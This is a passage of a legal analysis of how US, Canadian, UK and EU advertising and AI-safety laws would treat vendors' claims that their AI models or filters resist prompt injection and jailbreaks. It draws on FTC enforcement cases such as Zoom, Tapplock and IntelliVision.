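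For claims about health, safety or effectiveness, the FTC has generally asked for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The Federal Register (2016), in a policy statement on homeopathic drugs, gives the usual definition: tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate and reliable results. A vendor's own engineers may well be qualified, but their objectivity is in doubt if they chose the attacks after seeing which ones the filter catches. General acceptance by the profession is the hardest requirement to meet.

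A seller needs studies sound enough to support its claim. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Challenging False Advertising* describes a decision by the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, about a digestive supplement that i-Health advertised as "clinically shown" to work. NAD found that the company's clinical studies lacked reliable controls and blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received the real product. It concluded that the studies were too weak to support the "clinically shown" claims, and even many of the plainer claims about what the product did. An AI vendor whose "independent test" had no unprotected system for comparison could face much the same criticism.

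### When experts have no agreed test

Security specialists have no equivalent of medicine's controlled trial for testing resistance to prompt injection, and the law on substantiation can deal with this gap leniently or strictly.

On the lenient view, a seller can't be expected to follow an accepted procedure that doesn't exist, so the best available evidence should be enough. *Pfizer* gives this some support. The commissioners were willing to accept a literature review or informed expert judgment for some claims. They also said they would check only that tests existed, that their general quality was acceptable and that it was reasonable to rely on them, without trying to decide conclusively whether they were adequate. A vendor who ran a respectable test could therefore defend its claim even if a few experts disputed the test.

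On the strict view, a seller who can't prove a claim by an accepted method should not make it. In *FTC v. QT* (2008), a case about a bracelet for pain relief, a federal appeal court held that the seller of a product science doesn't understand must still prove that it works. The court wrote, "Proof is what separates an effect new to science from a swindle." The FTC likewise refused to lower the standard for homeopathic products, even though most have no valid studies behind them. It accepted, however, that sellers might avoid deception if they made clear to buyers that there is no scientific evidence that the products work.

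Even the strict view doesn't require a seller to explain how a product works. The bracelet's seller only had to show that people who wore it had less pain, and a vendor can likewise count the attacks a filter stops without knowing why it stops them. But the count covers only the attacks that somebody chose to try. It can therefore support "stopped 99% of the attacks in this test", but not "blocks 99% of prompt injections" if buyers take that to cover whatever they will face. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to narrow a claim, but not to accept weaker evidence for a broad one.

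### Who can demand the evidence

The FTC can ask for a seller's evidence in an informal letter or, if necessary, through a formal civil investigative demand. In the early years it sent similar demands to many companies in an industry at once and publicised them. By 1984 it had concluded that these rounds were costly and achieved little, and it switched to private requests to individual companies. The public rarely hears of an investigation before it ends. The law requires the seller to hold evidence but not to publish it, so a buyer may never see the evidence behind a "99%" claim.

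Some state officials have powers similar to the FTC's. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Substantiation of claims in advertising*, a supplier commits a deceptive act by making a factual claim to consumers without a reasonable basis at the time, or by failing to hand over the evidence when the attorney general asks for it in writing.

California's version is weaker. *Section 17508* (2023) of the California Business and Professions Code lets the attorney general, the director of consumer affairs and local prosecutors demand the facts behind a claim up to a year after it last appears. If the answer is inadequate, they can go to court to stop or change the claim, and can publish information about its truth. But the plaintiff must still prove a violation. Both states' rules also concern consumers, so they may not cover a filter sold only to corporate security teams. In New York, a 2026 law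 widened the attorney general's powers against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, according to the New York Insurance Association.

Customers generally can't demand the evidence. In 2003 the National Council Against Health Fraud, which had sued the homeopathic company King Bio, asked the California Court of Appeal to make advertisers prove their claims. The court refused and left the burden of proof on the plaintiff. FindLaw reports that a federal appeal court followed this ruling in 2017 when it rejected a suit over the supplement SeroVital. Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc* lists federal decisions from 2025 that still rely on the King Bio ruling. LexBlog's *Long Live the King Bio* (2017) notes that most states also let only public officials demand substantiation, notably for new technologies still being tested.

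Weak evidence doesn't by itself make a seller's claim false. JD Supra's *Lack of Substantiation Theories* describes a California suit in which the customer's expert criticised the studies behind a product. The trial judge ruled for the seller without a trial, reasoning that criticism of the studies did not prove the opposite of their findings. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2018, so a customer with a credible expert can at least get to trial. JD Supra adds that Illinois also requires private plaintiffs to show that a claim is actually false.

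Customers can't sue a seller merely for lacking substantiation, but they can sue over a false establishment claim, which states that proof exists when it doesn't. Tushnet (2016), in *Mullins v. Premier Nutrition Corp., 2016 WL 1534784, No. 13-cv-01271*, discusses a suit over a joint-health drink whose maker advertised it as clinically proven. Courts had struggled with whether such suits merely complain about missing substantiation. The judge let this one proceed because the customers were offering to prove a specific statement false. A vendor who writes "independently tested" without such a test can therefore expect legal trouble from customers as well as from the FTC.

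Competitors who sue under the Lanham Act are in much the same position. They must show that the statement was false or misleading, that it tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, that it was material, and that it injured them or is likely to. But when the advertisement relies on tests, they can prove falsity by showing that the tests don't prove what the seller says they do, as a federal appeal court held in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a case about motor oil.

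Investors have the hardest task because they must also show intent, and the CrowdStrike suit failed on that point. A seller's lack of evidence might help them if its executives knew about it, but otherwise it proves little.

These differences matter most for claims about measured performance. A single jailbreak refutes "cannot be jailbroken", but a competitor trying to refute "blocks 99%" would have to get access to the filter, run its own large test and persuade a court that its attacks were the right ones. The FTC can start by asking to see the seller's test.

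### Remedies and their limits

The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop making the claim, with civil penalties if the company disobeys. The process can take years. The makers of Geritol, a tonic they had advertised as a cure for fatigue, went through fifteen years of investigations and litigation before a court fined them more than $800,000, then the largest such judgment.

The FTC used to seek refunds for buyers directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That ended in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section allows injunctions but not refunds. The agency can still seek refunds under Section 19, but in an ordinary deception case it must first complete its own administrative proceedings and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A vendor who sincerely trusted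 a poor test might therefore have to drop its claim but could keep the revenue. Troutman notes that the FTC has responded partly by working with state attorneys general, who still have broad powers to obtain restitution under their own laws.

Competitors can get results faster because they can sue as soon as a campaign starts and ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the claim before trial. If they win, they may recover their losses, the cost of corrective advertising, the defendant's profits from the false claim and, in exceptional cases, their lawyers' fees. Customers who sue together can also get large sums. Apple agreed in May 2026 to a proposed $250 million settlement over AI features it had advertised before they were available.

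An NAD challenge costs less than a lawsuit and puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, but companies take part voluntarily. According to Citeline's *Salonpas Ad Claims Pass FTC Test After Firm Refuses NAD Review*, the drug company Hisamitsu declined to provide information for a review of its pain-relief patches. NAD referred the matter to the FTC, which declined to act.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

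Canada's Competition Act has a narrower and stricter rule than the FTC's. A business may not make a public claim about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life unless the claim is based on an "adequate and proper test" done beforehand, and the business must prove that it did the test. Expert judgment and literature reviews can satisfy the FTC, but they don't count as tests under the Canadian rule.

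Rogers, a large Canadian mobile carrier, advertised that its Chatr brand had fewer dropped calls than new competitors. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that in some cities Rogers had made it without first testing adequately against certain rivals. The court later imposed a penalty of C$500,000. By the same standard, a vendor that says its agent is "harder to attack than any rival" would have to test the rivals' agents as well as its own before making the claim.

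The "adequate and proper" standard allows different test methods, so Canadian courts would face the same disagreement among security experts as American ones. But under the Canadian rule, a seller that cannot design an adequate test cannot lawfully make a performance claim. Since June 2025, private parties, including competitors and consumer groups, have been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring such cases. Their American counterparts mostly lack this option.

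In the United Kingdom, the advertising industry's code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence, before publication, for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that can be proved. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the code, may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. The code covers companies' own websites, where AI vendors publish many of their claims. Anyone can complain for free, so a sceptical customer can prompt the kind of inquiry that usually needs a public official in the United States. The ASA publishes its rulings.

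The ASA can't impose fines. It mostly relies on publicity and on media companies refusing to carry offending advertisements, though it can refer persistent offenders to public authorities. A seller that isn't worried about bad publicity may not take a ruling seriously.

### Laws on statements about AI safety

California and New York have passed laws limiting what developers of the most powerful models may say about certain dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

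The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most claims about resistance to attack. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer's claim that users can't jailbreak its model into helping with such a weapon would be covered, but a claim that its email assistant ignores planted instructions usually would not, even if a failure leaked many bank statements. The law does not apply at all to companies that sell only filters or that build agents on rented models.

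SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to have evidence before making a claim, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believed in its safeguards but had never tested them would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable, so evidence may matter as a defence. The FTC's rule has no such defence, and good faith does not make up for missing evidence. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a statement that qualifies for the exemption could still expose the developer to FTC action.

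The good-faith exemption was added late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Since the penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a single violation can cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

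New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ban on false statements and the same exemption, and it too gives private parties no right to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

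Both laws require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in the model's system card, which reports the developer's safety tests. The public can then compare these disclosures with the marketing, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details. New York State Assembly bill *A. 11636* (2026) would go further and have an outside verifier check, among other things, whether a developer's public statements about these risks match the verifier's findings. The bill went to committee after its introduction in July 2026.

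The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to show their evidence, which the FTC's rule would let them keep in their files. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must make them resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter how they behave. In the instructions for each system, they must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which they have tested it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Before an applicant hides instructions in a CV, for instance, a company buying software to sort job applications should be able to read what the provider tested.

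These duties have not started yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the delay was partly to have technical standards ready first, so European regulators face the same lack of agreed tests. An ordinary email assistant or coding agent is usually not high-risk, in which case its seller will have no duty under these provisions to declare how well it resisted attack.

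## Enforcement against misleading security and privacy claims

The FTC has brought cases over weak security and false security promises since at least 2002. It has relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on privacy or data security. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined forty-seven of these cases.

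Misleading security claims fall into three groups. Some companies advertised a feature that did not exist. Others described a practice, such as restricting access to customers' data, that their staff did not follow. Others advertised a strength they had never tested. An investigator can usually check for a feature by examining the product's design, and for a practice by examining the company's records. Checking a strength generally requires attacking the product.

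### Features that did not exist

By June 2016 Zoom, the video-conferencing company, was telling customers that its meetings had end-to-end encryption. This means that only the participants hold the keys needed to decode a meeting, so the company carrying it cannot listen in. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc*, lists places where Zoom made this claim, including a pop-up in the app, the website, guides for healthcare customers and replies to people who had written in to ask. But Zoom's servers, some of them in China, kept keys that could decode the meetings. Only customers who hosted meetings on their own servers could get end-to-end encryption.

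The FTC alleged that Zoom made two more false statements about encryption. Zoom advertised 256-bit keys but used 128-bit keys, which give less protection. One blog post said the 256-bit keys made it "impossible for a hacker to grab anything" intelligible. Zoom also told customers that it stored recordings of their meetings encrypted, but it first kept them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

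The FTC could prove all of this without carrying out an attack, because whether the keys were on Zoom's servers was a fact it could check. It did not allege that anyone had used the keys to eavesdrop. As evidence that buyers cared about encryption, it cited a 2017 post in which Zoom listed encryption as one reason for its growth.

In April 2020 Zoom apologised and conceded a discrepancy between the accepted definition of end-to-end encryption and "how we were using it". "Prompt injection protection" has no such accepted definition, so the FTC could hold a seller only to what reasonable buyers take the phrase to mean.

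The FTC also alleged that Zoom had not checked its software for security flaws before releasing updates and was a year or more behind in installing patches. One update in 2018 secretly installed a program on Mac computers that bypassed a safety prompt in Apple's browser. Zoom described the update in its release notes as "Minor bug fixes". The program reached more than 3.8 million people in the United States.

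Under the FTC's final order, Zoom may not misrepresent its security features or how well it protects users' information. Its security staff must review all new meeting software before release. The company must scan its networks every quarter and fix serious flaws within thirty days or record why it hasn't. At least once a year, it must also run a penetration test, in which testers try to break into its network. An outside assessor approved by the FTC must review the security programme every two years for twenty years, without relying mainly on what Zoom's managers say.

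Zoom's users got no money from the company's settlement with the FTC. LexBlog's *FTC Announces Settlement With Zoom Regarding Data Security Practices* (2020) reports that two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, dissented partly for that reason. The other three thought the settlement's new security measures and ban on misrepresentations were enough.

Henry Schein sold Dentrix G5, office software for dentists, with a brochure promising "new encryption capabilities that can help keep patient records safe and secure". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc*, the supplier of the software's database had warned Henry Schein in November 2010, well before the launch, that its method of protecting data was proprietary, publicly untested, and weaker than standard encryption. In June 2013 a government computer security team called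 the method a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the supplier agreed to rename it "Data Camouflage". Henry Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months.

The claim could have harmed dentists even if nobody ever stole a file. Dentists who lose properly encrypted records do not have to notify their patients, so a dentist who believed the brochure might have failed to tell patients about a breach when required to. The FTC (2016) announced that the company would pay $250,000, stop misleading customers about encryption, and tell everyone who bought the software during the campaign that it did not provide industry-standard encryption.

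A vendor does not escape the FTC by selling its filter only to companies. Henry Schein's customers were businesses, as were most of Zoom's paying customers. An agent maker that rents its model may receive warnings from the model's developer, for example in a system card, much as Henry Schein did from its supplier. It would then have trouble claiming that it did not know about the weaknesses.

### Practices that companies did not follow

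LifeLock charged $10 a month for protection against identity theft and advertised it by showing its chief executive's Social Security number on the side of a truck. One ad mentioned people whose identities had been stolen and promised that LifeLock "protects against this ever happening to you. Guaranteed."

In 2010 the FTC alleged that the fraud alerts LifeLock placed on customers' credit files could not fully protect customers from identity theft. The alerts asked lenders to check an applicant's identity before opening an account. They did nothing to stop thieves from using a customer's existing accounts, which was the most common kind of identity theft. They worked best against thieves opening new accounts, which made up only 17% of incidents in an FTC survey, but even careful lenders could sometimes be fooled.

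This was a claim about strength, but the FTC could refute it without testing the product, because the product did not address most of the threat. A filter company would have the same problem if it advertised protection against prompt injection for an agent that reads email and web pages, but its filter scanned only email.

LifeLock also told customers that it encrypted all their stored data and that only employees who needed to know the data could see it. The FTC alleged that both statements were false. LifeLock paid $11 million to the FTC for refunds and $1 million to 35 state attorneys general. It agreed to stop misrepresenting its service and its data security, and to set up a security programme that outsiders would assess every two years for twenty years.

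Five years later, the FTC accused LifeLock of contempt of court for breaking this agreement. It alleged that for about a year and a half from October 2012, the company failed to maintain the required security programme while advertising that it protected data with the same high-level safeguards as financial institutions. The FTC also alleged that LifeLock falsely promised alerts "as soon as" it saw a sign of identity theft, and failed to keep the required records. LifeLock settled for $100 million.

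Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, objected that reputable outside firms had certified during this period that LifeLock met the payment card industry's security standard and others, and that there was no evidence of a breach of subscribers' data. A finding of contempt requires clear and convincing evidence, which she thought the certifications made very hard to produce. LifeLock also pointed out, in a statement quoted in AFP's *Identity-theft security firm LifeLock fined $100M for lapses* (2015), that the FTC had not alleged any theft of customers' data.

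The majority replied, in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015), that a certificate is an important consideration but "certifications alone will not suffice" if the agency finds security failures that put customers' information at risk. Outsiders can't tell who was right about LifeLock, because the FTC filed its contempt motion under seal. Still, the majority's position is sensible in general. A certificate shows that a company met a particular standard when somebody checked, and LifeLock had promised something broader and continuous. The lack of a known breach is also weak evidence of good security, for the reasons Herley gave.

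The web host GoDaddy advertised "24/7 threat monitoring" and "award-winning security", and suffered several breaches between 2019 and 2022, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Enforcement Action Against GoDaddy for Cybersecurity Failures*. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy did not monitor for threats, secure its connections to consumer data, or use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Mondaq's *FTC Action Against GoDaddy Reinforces Urgency of Strong Data Security Practices* adds that the company did not keep an inventory of its equipment and software, manage software updates, or assess the risks to its hosting services. The order, which became final in May 2025, requires a security programme and, according to the FTC, an outside review of it every two years.

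"24/7 threat monitoring" describes a practice that GoDaddy either followed or didn't. "Award-winning security" is less straightforward, since a company can win an award and still lack multi-factor authentication. The FTC was evidently concerned with the net impression that GoDaddy had at least the standard protections.

The FTC took a similar approach to Illusory Systems, which advertised itself as "security-first" and ran the Nomad bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In June 2022 the company released code that the FTC considered inadequately tested, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Announces Settlement With Crypto Firm Over Exploited Security Vulnerability* (2026). That August, hackers exploited a flaw in the code and stole about $186 million. The company recovered some of the money, but customers still lost about $100 million, the National Law Review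 reports. It adds that the company allegedly did not use secure coding practices, had no process for handling reports of flaws, and had not adopted technology that could have limited the losses.

"Security-first" is about as vague as "industry-leading protection", and the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed claims based on similar praise. The FTC apparently read the phrase as a promise of careful software development, but it may not have needed to rely on it. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the law "requires companies to take reasonable security measures", which would apply even to a company that had advertised nothing.

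Under the order proposed in December 2025, Illusory would have to return the recovered money to customers and set up a security programme. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* gives the order's length as ten years. The orders against Zoom and LifeLock required outside assessments for twenty years.

### Strength that nobody had tested

Tapplock, a Canadian company, sold padlocks that opened with a fingerprint or a phone app. It advertised them as "Bold. Sturdy. Secure" and said their design made them "unbreakable". In June 2018 security researchers found that they could open some of the locks within seconds by unscrewing the back panel. They also found software flaws that could have let a stranger open any Tapplock nearby or read every user's account, including the location of each lock. Another flaw kept owners from effectively revoking access they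 had shared.

Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that Tapplock had promised secure locks but "failed to even test if that claim was true". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* summarises the complaint's two counts. The first was that Tapplock had told consumers its locks were secure when they were not. The second was that it had falsely claimed to take reasonable precautions and follow industry best practices to protect users' data. To support the second count, the FTC alleged that the company had not looked for foreseeable risks, for example by penetration testing, and had no written security standards or adequate security training for the staff who designed and tested its software. Threatpost quotes a further allegation that Tapplock had no security programme at all until the researchers found the flaws.

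ZwillGen's *Not So Safe and Secure* (2020) observes that the case started with the researchers' results rather than a data breach. Most people also learn about weaknesses in AI models from public demonstrations, so a vendor should expect an investigator to read what independent testers have published about its product.

The first count relied on the word "secure" rather than "unbreakable", which was probably prudent. Tapplock could have defended "unbreakable" by arguing that nobody expects a padlock to survive everything, but a lock that opens in seconds is not secure by any reasonable definition.

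The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Tapplock, Inc* prohibits the company from misrepresenting how secure its devices are or how well it protects personal information. The company must test its network for known kinds of weakness every four months, run a penetration test every year, and repeat both within thirty days of a security incident. An outside assessor must review the security programme every two years for twenty years, and a senior manager must certify each year that the company has complied.

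A claim that a model resists jailbreaks would usually belong in the same group as Tapplock's, because resistance is a strength that only shows under attack. Different wording can put the claim in another group. "Our filter scans every message before the model sees it" describes a feature, and "We red-team every release" describes a practice (in red teaming, people or programs test a system by playing the attacker). An investigator could check either statement without attempting a jailbreak.

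Tapplock is an imperfect precedent for AI vendors, however. The company had apparently done no relevant testing, whereas a large AI developer will almost always have run some tests before release. The dispute would then be about whether those tests were good enough, which none of these cases settled. The FTC also alleged that Tapplock's claim was false, which was easy to show because the lock could be taken apart in seconds. If a model gives way only after several days of expert attack, the parties could argue indefinitely about whether it is "secure". The FTC would probably do better to allege that the vendor had no reasonable basis for the claim, as it did with Aspercreme.

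The Tapplock order also did not require the company to have test results before calling its locks secure again; it only forbade misrepresentation. The tests it required every four months and every year were of the company's network, although it also required Tapplock to check more generally that its safeguards worked. The FTC went further in its 2024 case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, by requiring competent testing to support future claims. This remedy is more useful for security claims because it settles in advance who has to produce the evidence.

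### Settlements without rulings

All six companies settled. Tapplock and Zoom neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, except that they admitted the facts needed to establish the agency's jurisdiction. The "Findings" in each of their orders contain only the company's address and a statement that the FTC has jurisdiction in the public interest. When the FTC announced the 2010 LifeLock settlement, it explained that a complaint "is not a finding or ruling" that the defendant broke the law. Summaries often present allegations as findings. Mondaq, for example, writes that the agency acted against GoDaddy "after finding" that it had failed to protect its customers.

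A company may settle because it is guilty or because settling is cheaper than a trial, and the resulting order binds only that company. Other companies still study these orders to learn what the FTC expects, and DFRLab argues that the agency has in effect built up a body of "reasonable" cybersecurity practices through its cases. That guidance is useful, but it mostly reflects what the FTC asked for and what defendants were willing to accept.

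In January 2017 the FTC sued the American subsidiary of D-Link, which makes routers and internet cameras, over claims such as "Easy to secure" and "Advanced network security". The FTC alleged that the company had left well-known and easily preventable flaws in its products. D-Link contested the suit, and in September 2017 James Donato, a federal judge in California, dismissed three of the six counts but allowed the FTC to amend its complaint.

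The most important of these was the count alleging an unfair practice. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Donato noted that the agency had not identified anyone who had lost money or data because of the flaws, and he thought a possibility of harm was not enough. He added that the count might have been stronger if the FTC had linked it to the advertising, since people who buy a device that is less secure than promised have arguably already lost something.

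Three deception counts survived, and the case settled in July 2019, before trial. D-Link agreed to run a software security programme that included testing products for flaws before release, with outside assessments every two years for ten years. It paid nothing and did not admit liability.

Donato's ruling makes the wording of advertisements more important. If hackers have already stolen $186 million, the FTC can show injury whatever the company promised. If a product has a serious weakness but no known victims, the agency will find it easier to prove that the company made a false claim about the product than to prove injury. An AI vendor that says nothing about prompt injection may therefore be harder to sue than one that promises protection, at least until somebody is harmed. Rewarding silence is awkward, but it is hard to avoid in any system that punishes false statements.

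In 2018, a federal appeal court limited the FTC's remedies in a case brought by LabMD, a medical testing laboratory. The court struck down an FTC order requiring LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not tell the company specifically what to do or stop doing. Ohlhausen had made a related complaint about LifeLock in 2015, when she accused her colleagues of enforcing standards that the 2010 order had not adequately disclosed. The Tapplock and Zoom orders came after the LabMD ruling, and their fixed testing schedules are much easier to enforce than a requirement for "reasonable" security.

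The FTC also often collects little or nothing for a first offence. Tapplock and Zoom paid no money, and Henry Schein paid $250,000, so a vendor that thought only about money might reasonably risk one exaggerated claim. The serious financial risk comes from breaking an order. In 2020, each violation of the Tapplock order could have cost the company up to $43,280, and LifeLock's second settlement cost more than eight times as much as its first.

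### Selling to the government

A vendor with government customers takes a bigger risk, because the False Claims Act lets the United States recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15% to 30%, which gives an engineer who knows that a product failed its security tests a financial reason to report it.

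James Glenn, who worked for a Danish partner of the network equipment company Cisco, discovered in 2008 that hackers could break into Cisco's software for managing surveillance cameras. He reported the problem to Cisco and sued under the False Claims Act in 2011, alleging that Cisco had kept selling the software to federal and state agencies despite knowing about the flaws. In July 2019, Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million. It said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to get into a customer's system.

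Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, settled with the Justice Department for $9.8 million in July 2025. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. It also alleged that Illumina falsely told the agencies the software met recognised cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. A former Illumina director brought the suit and received $1.9 million. The department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not any breach had occurred.

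Neither settlement depended on proof of a breach. The government's theory is that an agency that pays for a secure product and gets an insecure one has overpaid from the first day, even if no attacker ever finds the flaw. But both settlements, like the FTC's, ended without a ruling on liability. A company that went to court could still argue that the government would have bought the product anyway, because a false statement counts under the Act only if it was material to the decision to pay.

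Illumina's alleged misstatements were mostly about practices and standards, while Cisco allegedly knew of a specific flaw. A vendor that sold a federal agency an agent that "cannot be jailbroken", when its own testers had recorded successful jailbreaks, would be in much the same position as Cisco. If the vendor had never tested the agent, the government would have to argue that making the claim without evidence was reckless. That argument could well succeed for a product whose main purpose is protection.

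## Enforcement against unsupported claims about AI systems

In December 2024 the FTC announced its case against IntelliVision, a face recognition company, over a claim much like "cannot be jailbroken". Since late 2018, IntelliVision had said on its website that its protection against spoofing (showing the camera a fake) meant the system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the software was used in a home security system and a touch panel that people could unlock with their faces. If the claim was wrong, a burglar with a picture of the owner might have been able to get in.

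The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading, or unsubstantiated when IntelliVision made it. Any one of these would be enough, so the agency did not need to show that the product was insecure, unlike in the Tapplock case. It did not allege that anyone had fooled the system.

IntelliVision had apparently done some testing, which makes it a better precedent for AI vendors than Tapplock. The FTC alleged that the company's tests of its anti-spoofing technology were not "sufficient to support its unqualified claim" and did not examine how well the technology worked for different demographic groups. The FTC did not explain what else was wrong with the tests, but the word "unqualified" strongly suggests that the claim was too broad, since no finite number of photographs can show that a system cannot be fooled by a photograph. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman,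 supported this count "without reservation" because the company had too little evidence for "that categorical claim". The same tests might well have supported a statement of how many photographs the system had rejected.

### Public results and ambiguous words

IntelliVision also told potential trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which publishes its test results, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. As of 19 December 2023, IntelliVision was not among the 100 best on NIST's measure of how often an algorithm fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. The FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading. It did not allege, as an alternative, that the claim merely lacked substantiation.

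A vendor that claims its agent is "harder to attack than any rival" takes a similar risk if the agent has done badly in a public contest. The vendor could argue that one contest covers only certain scenarios and that another might have ranked the agents differently. That argument is more plausible for prompt injection than for face recognition, where NIST has compared many algorithms under the same conditions. A vendor that stays out of contests would still need other evidence that its agent is harder to attack than its rivals.

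The FTC also disputed IntelliVision's claim that it had trained its software on millions of faces. The company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of each. A filter company could exaggerate in the same way by using a program to reword a few thousand attacks, then advertising that it had tested its filter on a million. Buyers would probably assume that the million attacks differed in more than their wording.

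IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although NIST's results showed that its error rates varied by sex and region of birth. In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Ferguson wrote that people disagree about what makes software biased, and that he was not voting to settle the matter. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, he wrote, it had to bear "the burden of substantiating all reasonable interpretations", including that error rates are equal across groups.

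By the same reasoning, a seller who promises protection against "prompt injection" without defining it would need evidence for both the direct and indirect forms, and perhaps for jailbreaks too. Defining the term next to the claim would take much less work than gathering all that evidence.

### What the order counts as testing

The FTC voted 5-0 in January 2025 to finalize its order against IntelliVision. For twenty years, the company may not make claims about the effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias of its face recognition, or about how well it detects spoofing, unless "competent and reliable testing" supports them. IntelliVision paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $51,744.

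The FTC's order sets several conditions for such testing. First, IntelliVision must possess the results and rely on them when it makes the claim. It therefore can't justify a claim with a study its marketing staff had never seen.

The testing must also draw on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. For an injection filter, that presumably means people who know how to attack AI systems, because engineers who know only how the filter works may not think of the attacks it misses.

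Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively. For AI security, evaluating the tests is harder than conducting them because people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A vendor would have trouble meeting this condition if its own staff decided, after seeing the results, which successful attacks were too minor to count.

Lastly, experts in the profession must generally accept that the testing yields accurate and reliable results. The definition closely follows the FTC's longstanding definition of scientific evidence, except that it covers only testing. A literature review or an expert's opinion would no longer be enough by itself. This makes the order similar to Canada's rule on performance claims.

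For every test, IntelliVision must document the date, method and result, the number and source of the images, how many different people they show, and how it altered the images. It must also record anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". For an AI vendor, equivalent records would include successful attacks, customer complaints and warnings from outside researchers.

### How testers measure spoofing

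An international standard, ISO (2023), covers how to test spoof detection and report the results, so IntelliVision can find a method that experts accept. Accredited laboratories use the standard to test products, and one of them, iBeta, describes its procedure in *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. At the first of its three levels, iBeta's testers aim for about 150 attacks with each type of fake, mixed with 50 attempts by genuine users. They may spend no more than $30 on materials at this level and $300 at the second.

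| Level | Time for each type of fake | Tester's experience | Attacks that may succeed | Genuine users the system may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | None | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days | At least one earlier test of this kind | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 days | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research | 5% | 10% |

A product can therefore pass the hardest level even if one attack in twenty succeeds. iBeta publishes letters that name the product, the level and the version tested, but it does not certify products, and it warns that a result is valid only for that version. A company with one of these letters could truthfully advertise that its product passed the test, but not that nobody can fool it.

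Other public tests support the same conclusion. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attempted spoofs. For some of the nine types of spoof, every algorithm had a high error rate. Photographs and screens, the subject of IntelliVision's claim, were among the easiest to detect. Four algorithms missed virtually none of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of genuine faces. But when NIST changed how the same images were framed, all the algorithms did worse, and the best one missed 0.5%.

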